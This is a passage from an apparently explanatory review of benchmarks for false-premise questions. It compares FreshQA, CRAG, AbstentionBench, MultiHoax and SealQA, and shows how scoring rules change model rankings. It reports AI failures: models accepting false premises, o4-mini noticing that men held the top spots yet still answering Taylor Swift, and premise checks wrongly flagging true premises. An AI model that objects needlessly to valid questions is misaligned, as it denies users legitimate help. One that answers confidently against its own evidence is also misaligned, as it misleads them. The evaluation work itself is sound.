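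Reasoning before answering has mixed effects. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims presupposed at five levels of strength. Reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy from 74.7% to 80.0% at the weakest level and from 36.5% to 55.2% at the strongest. *IRB* (2026), a set of automatically generated factual questions, found reasoning models generally more reliable, although all models struggled with false premises, especially without search. But in Wang and colleagues' fact-checking test on cancer, reasoning reduced the number of true presuppositions that Gemini accepted from 38 to 25. Gains on false premises may therefore come partly from models objecting more often, even to true premises.

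### Objecting only when evidence contradicts the premise

One answer to this problem is to treat a lack of support differently from a contradiction. In *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) have a model convert each question into a simple logical statement, such as that a certain film was nominated for a certain award. A search program then finds the closest matching facts in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, and a model compares the statement with these facts. The system adds a note to the question that it contains a false premise only if the statement and the facts conflict, so valid questions should reach the answering model unchanged.

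On questions built from Wikidata, the best version of the method detected 94% of false premises and wrongly flagged 1% of valid ones. GPT-4o-mini, when simply asked whether a question had a false premise, detected 44% and wrongly flagged 27%. On FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia text, the method caught 94% of false claims but wrongly flagged 16% of true ones. If 13% of users' questions had false premises, the FEVER rates would produce more wrong flags than right ones.

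Qin and colleagues also compared their targeted note with a general warning that the question may contain a false premise. For GPT-4o-mini, each raised answer accuracy from 83.8% to 92.4%. For Qwen2.5, the warning lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 86.7%, while the targeted note raised it to 95.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 105 questions, so the difference between the warning and the note for Qwen2.5 would be nine questions.

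This test was also easier than FreshQA. It used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of a *Lord of the Rings* film, and counted "No" as correct. The model is asked directly whether the false claim is true, instead of being asked a question that assumes it, so it doesn't have to volunteer a correction. The questions came from an existing dataset, KG-FPQ, built from part of Wikidata. The method searches the same kind of database, so the relevant facts were usually there to find. Even then, a database normally lists who was in a film and not who wasn't, so the system must determine when a missing entry amounts to a contradiction. This is harder for recent events, because their records are often incomplete.

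Training may offer another way to reduce needless objections. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) addresses a related but different problem, questions that lack necessary information. It rewards a model for asking for the missing information, giving a conditional answer or abstaining. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 51.73 on handling such questions, compared with 8.66 after training that rewarded only correct answers. Its average on LiveBench, a test of ordinary tasks, matched that of the model trained only on correct answers. A similar reward for false premises would have to penalize rejecting a true premise as well as accepting a false one.

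## What have later benchmarks found, and how do their scoring rules change the picture?

On FreshQA, a response either gets credit or doesn't. If someone asks when the UK adopted the euro, a model that replies "I don't know" gets the same zero as one that invents a date. Later benchmarks give these two responses different scores, and this can change which model ranks higher.

### A penalty for wrong answers

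*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has 4,409 questions for systems that search before they answer. Of these, 525 (12%) have a false premise. For example, one asks for the name of Taylor Swift's rap album before she moved to pop, but she had released no rap album. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. "I don't know" counts as missing, as does a request to clarify the question. The system's truthfulness score is the average of these points.

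Suppose two systems each answer 100 false-premise questions. System A rebuts 50 of the premises and accepts the other 50. System B rebuts 40 and says "I don't know" to the other 60. FreshQA would rank A first, with 50% accuracy to B's 40%. CRAG would rank B first, with an average score of 0.40 to A's 0, because A's errors cancel its rebuttals under CRAG's rule.

Which ranking is better depends on the use. A corrects more false beliefs than B, but it also reinforces 50 of them, while B reinforces none. With CRAG's penalty, a definite answer raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. On FreshQA, a wrong guess does not lower the score.

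The penalty also makes denying everything unfamiliar a bad strategy. In April 2023, only 31 of FreshQA's 266 questions about knowledge since 2022 had a false premise. A model that rejected all 266 premises would get 31 questions right, so it would score higher on FreshQA than a model that always said "I don't know". Under CRAG's rule, the first model would average −0.77 and the second would average 0.

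The rule also affects how real systems rank. When the CRAG team tested five commercial systems in mid-2024, ChatGPT Plus gave perfect or acceptable answers to 73.1% of all questions and Gemini Advanced to 70.9%. But ChatGPT Plus was wrong more often (25.0% against 16.6%), so its truthfulness score was lower (41.5% against 49.3%).

Whether search helps also depends on the scoring rule. Search results and database entries raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 33.5% to 43.6%, but they also raised its share of wrong answers from 13.5% to 30.1%. Its truthfulness score fell from 20.0% to 13.4%. The model answered "I don't know" about half as often, and the added answers were more often wrong than right.

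Yang and colleagues found that simple set-ups of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had low truthfulness scores on false-premise questions, and that the commercial systems did much better. Some of that gap may come from the grading. The simple set-ups were prompted to answer "invalid question" if the premise was false, and the published grading prompt accepts only those exact words, so a correction such as "Taylor Swift has never released a rap album" would fail. Human graders judged the commercial systems' replies and could accept such a correction. The exact-words rule can also be too generous, since a model can answer "invalid question" for a mistaken reason, as in FreshQA's example about Messi's second World Cup.

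### Counting "I don't know" as a success

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model should not answer directly, such as those with a false premise, an unknown answer or missing necessary information. The main measure is recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstains.

The benchmark defines abstention broadly enough to include rebuttals. For the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", the grading prompt accepts both "Leopards don't have wings" and a refusal to help. A model could therefore score 100% on false premises without correcting any of them. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Its prompt includes the label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which could bias its judgments.

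The benchmark takes its false-premise questions from four collections, including FalseQA and (QA)², and uses FreshQA only to test outdated knowledge. The researchers compared FreshQA's October and December 2024 versions and treated a question as unanswerable if its reference answer had changed. On these questions, a model can get credit for an approximate answer with a disclaimer about its cutoff, whereas FreshQA's Strict mode often denies credit for such disclaimers.

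This may be one reason why Llama 3.1 8B, when tested, had a recall of 95% on outdated information but only 53% on false premises, its lowest score among the six kinds of question. Average recall varied little with model size, at 66% for Llama 3.1 8B, 64% for 70B and 68% for 405B.

The best-known result is that reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average. This figure is a drop in percentage points and comes from two open models, each compared with the model it was built on. Recall fell from 66% to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and from 71% to 43% for s1.1 32B, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by three and five points, respectively. The recall figures average over all the datasets, so they don't show how much worse the models became on false premises. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise sets, although its overall recall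 was slightly lower.

The two open models often included doubts in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards favor confident answers. If so, those rewards have the same weakness as a benchmark that scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer.

They also tried a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that told it, among other things, to question incorrect assumptions. The prompt raised recall with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). Precision depends on the mix of questions, so this result may not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that premise checks cause many needless objections. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and, wrongly, on 10% of ordinary ones. If half of the questions are unanswerable, its precision is 89%. If 13% are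 unanswerable, which is Wang and colleagues' estimate for false premises in real conversations, its precision is 54%.

### Not knowing and noticing

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) designed *MultiHoax* to distinguish detecting a false premise from not knowing the answer. Finding the error in each of its 700 questions requires several facts. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A correct response requires identifying these as the 2016 Games and recognizing that no Iranian won that class. Hassan Yazdani, one of the answer options, did win gold there, but at 74 kg.

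Each question offers three plausible answers and "I do not know", and only "I do not know" counts as correct. A model that chooses it then has to give its reason, either uncertainty or false information in the question.

In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" for 46% of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro for 29% and GPT-4o for 23%. Random guessing would give 25%. The scores for recognizing the false premise were 23%, 26% and 25%. These can't be shares of all questions, because models got the follow-up only after choosing "I do not know", and GPT-4o's second score is higher than its first. If they are shares of the "I do not know" answers, Claude recognized the false premise in about 11% of all questions, Gemini in 8% and GPT-4o in 6%. Most of the apparent successes would then be cases where the model admitted ignorance without recognizing the false premise.

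The multiple-choice format is artificial because it has no option for "the question is wrong", but accuracy was no better when the models wrote their own answers with a short explanation: 46% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4o and 18% for Gemini. The questions were also hard to write. In a second review, 124 of the 700 had no false premise or left the reviewer unsure, and the team revised them.

The table shows how systems A and B score under the different rules. Both MultiHoax scores are shares of all questions, calculated on the assumption that a system chooses "I do not know" whenever it would rebut the premise.

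| Scoring rule | System A: 50 rebuttals, 50 premises accepted | System B: 40 rebuttals, 60 "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 50% | 40% |
| CRAG | 0 | 0.40 |
| AbstentionBench | 50% | 100% |
| MultiHoax, "I do not know" | 50% | 100% |
| MultiHoax, false premise recognized | 50% | 40% |

### SealQA: questions chosen because models fail them

Tu Vu's group at Virginia Tech followed FreshQA with a much harder test, *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), made up of questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They tried candidate questions on several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with and without search. The core set, Seal-0, has 111 questions, all of which every model failed in 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard adds other difficult questions, for a total of 254.

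About 11 of the 254 questions have a false premise. One asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a cube can never be the sum of two positive cubes. But the wording closely resembles a famous fact about 1,729, the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways, so most search results point to the wrong answer.

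Another question in SealQA is who was the only woman to lead Spotify's yearly ranking of artists by streams three times running, from 2020 to 2022. The correct answer is "No one". The reasoning from OpenAI's o4-mini included the fact that men had held the top spots, which refutes the premise. But the model then reinterpreted the question as probably meaning the top female artist, and answered Taylor Swift.

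SealQA's automatic grader, GPT-4o mini, labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its labels matched human ratings on 98 of 100 answers. Its prompt has no special rule for false premises, so it would accept a bare "No one" on the Spotify question, whereas FreshQA rejects a bare "Zero" on the Jeremy Corbyn question. The main score is the share of correct answers, so SealQA would rank system A above system B, as FreshQA does. The "not attempted" label still shows how often a model declined to answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout declined more often than GPT-4.1 and o3, so they would benefit from a penalty for wrong answers.

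The table gives the number of correct answers on the 11 false-premise questions and the overall accuracy on Seal-Hard. The OpenAI chat models used ChatGPT's built-in search, while the two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, used FreshPrompt.

| Model | False premise, no search | False premise, search | All questions, no search | All questions, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
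| o3 | not reported | 3 | not reported | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 6 | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 4 | 10.6% | 16.9% |

Eleven questions are far too few to measure a model's ability. If they were a random sample, GPT-5's six correct answers would be compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 79%. But they are not random, because the researchers revised questions until several models failed. GPT-4.1 was one of the models they used for this selection, which partly explains its low score. GPT-5 was not, so comparing the two is unfair to GPT-4.1.

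Pham and colleagues also warn about contamination, because they tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is September 2024 and some questions concern 2025, so it is more likely to have found the dataset through search than to have seen it in training. That would affect its six correct answers with search more than its four without search.

The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers with unlimited access to Google and up to 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions. The best researcher scored 64.0%, and o3 scored 28.0% on the same sample.

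### FreshPrompt against built-in search

SealQA also found that FreshPrompt made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's score on Seal-Hard as a whole. The model scored 15.0% without search and 14.6% with FreshPrompt, a difference of one question. With ChatGPT's built-in search, it scored 20.5%, a gain of about 14 questions over no search.

DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 22.4% to 11.0% with FreshPrompt. It rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions about 2025, but fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change. The search results supplied some new information but also led the model to abandon many correct answers. Self-Ask generally did better than FreshPrompt on this benchmark, although FreshPrompt had beaten it on FreshQA. Pham and colleagues explain that FreshPrompt searches for the question directly, which brings up more misleading results for questions designed to produce them.

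Built-in search doesn't always help. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 13.8% to 11.8% with it. Even when GPT-4.1 received a page that contained or implied the answer, and no misleading pages, it got just 48.0% right.

However, FreshPrompt seems to have helped with false premises. The researchers tested 11 models with it, including small ones. Without search, the models gave three correct answers out of 121 on the false-premise questions. With FreshPrompt they gave 16, and no model did worse on these questions. Even DeepSeek-R1 went from zero to two, although its overall score halved. Two of the researchers also read a sample of responses and found that GPT-4.1 detected false premises better with FreshPrompt. As on FreshQA, the method's worked examples may explain some of the improvement. The 121 responses are much weaker evidence than answers to 121 different questions would be, because all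 the models answered the same 11 questions.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest model with a published false-premise score on these four benchmarks. None of the four papers reports a current score on FreshQA's own false-premise questions, so they can't show how much of the 2023 problem remains in late-2026 models.

Full Fact has tested newer chatbots, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its 2026 trial. But its reporters asked neutral questions, such as whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. The chatbots had to judge an openly stated claim, which is easier than noticing one assumed in the question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the central misinformation behind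 some of the more sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current or failed to recognize that a policy had changed.
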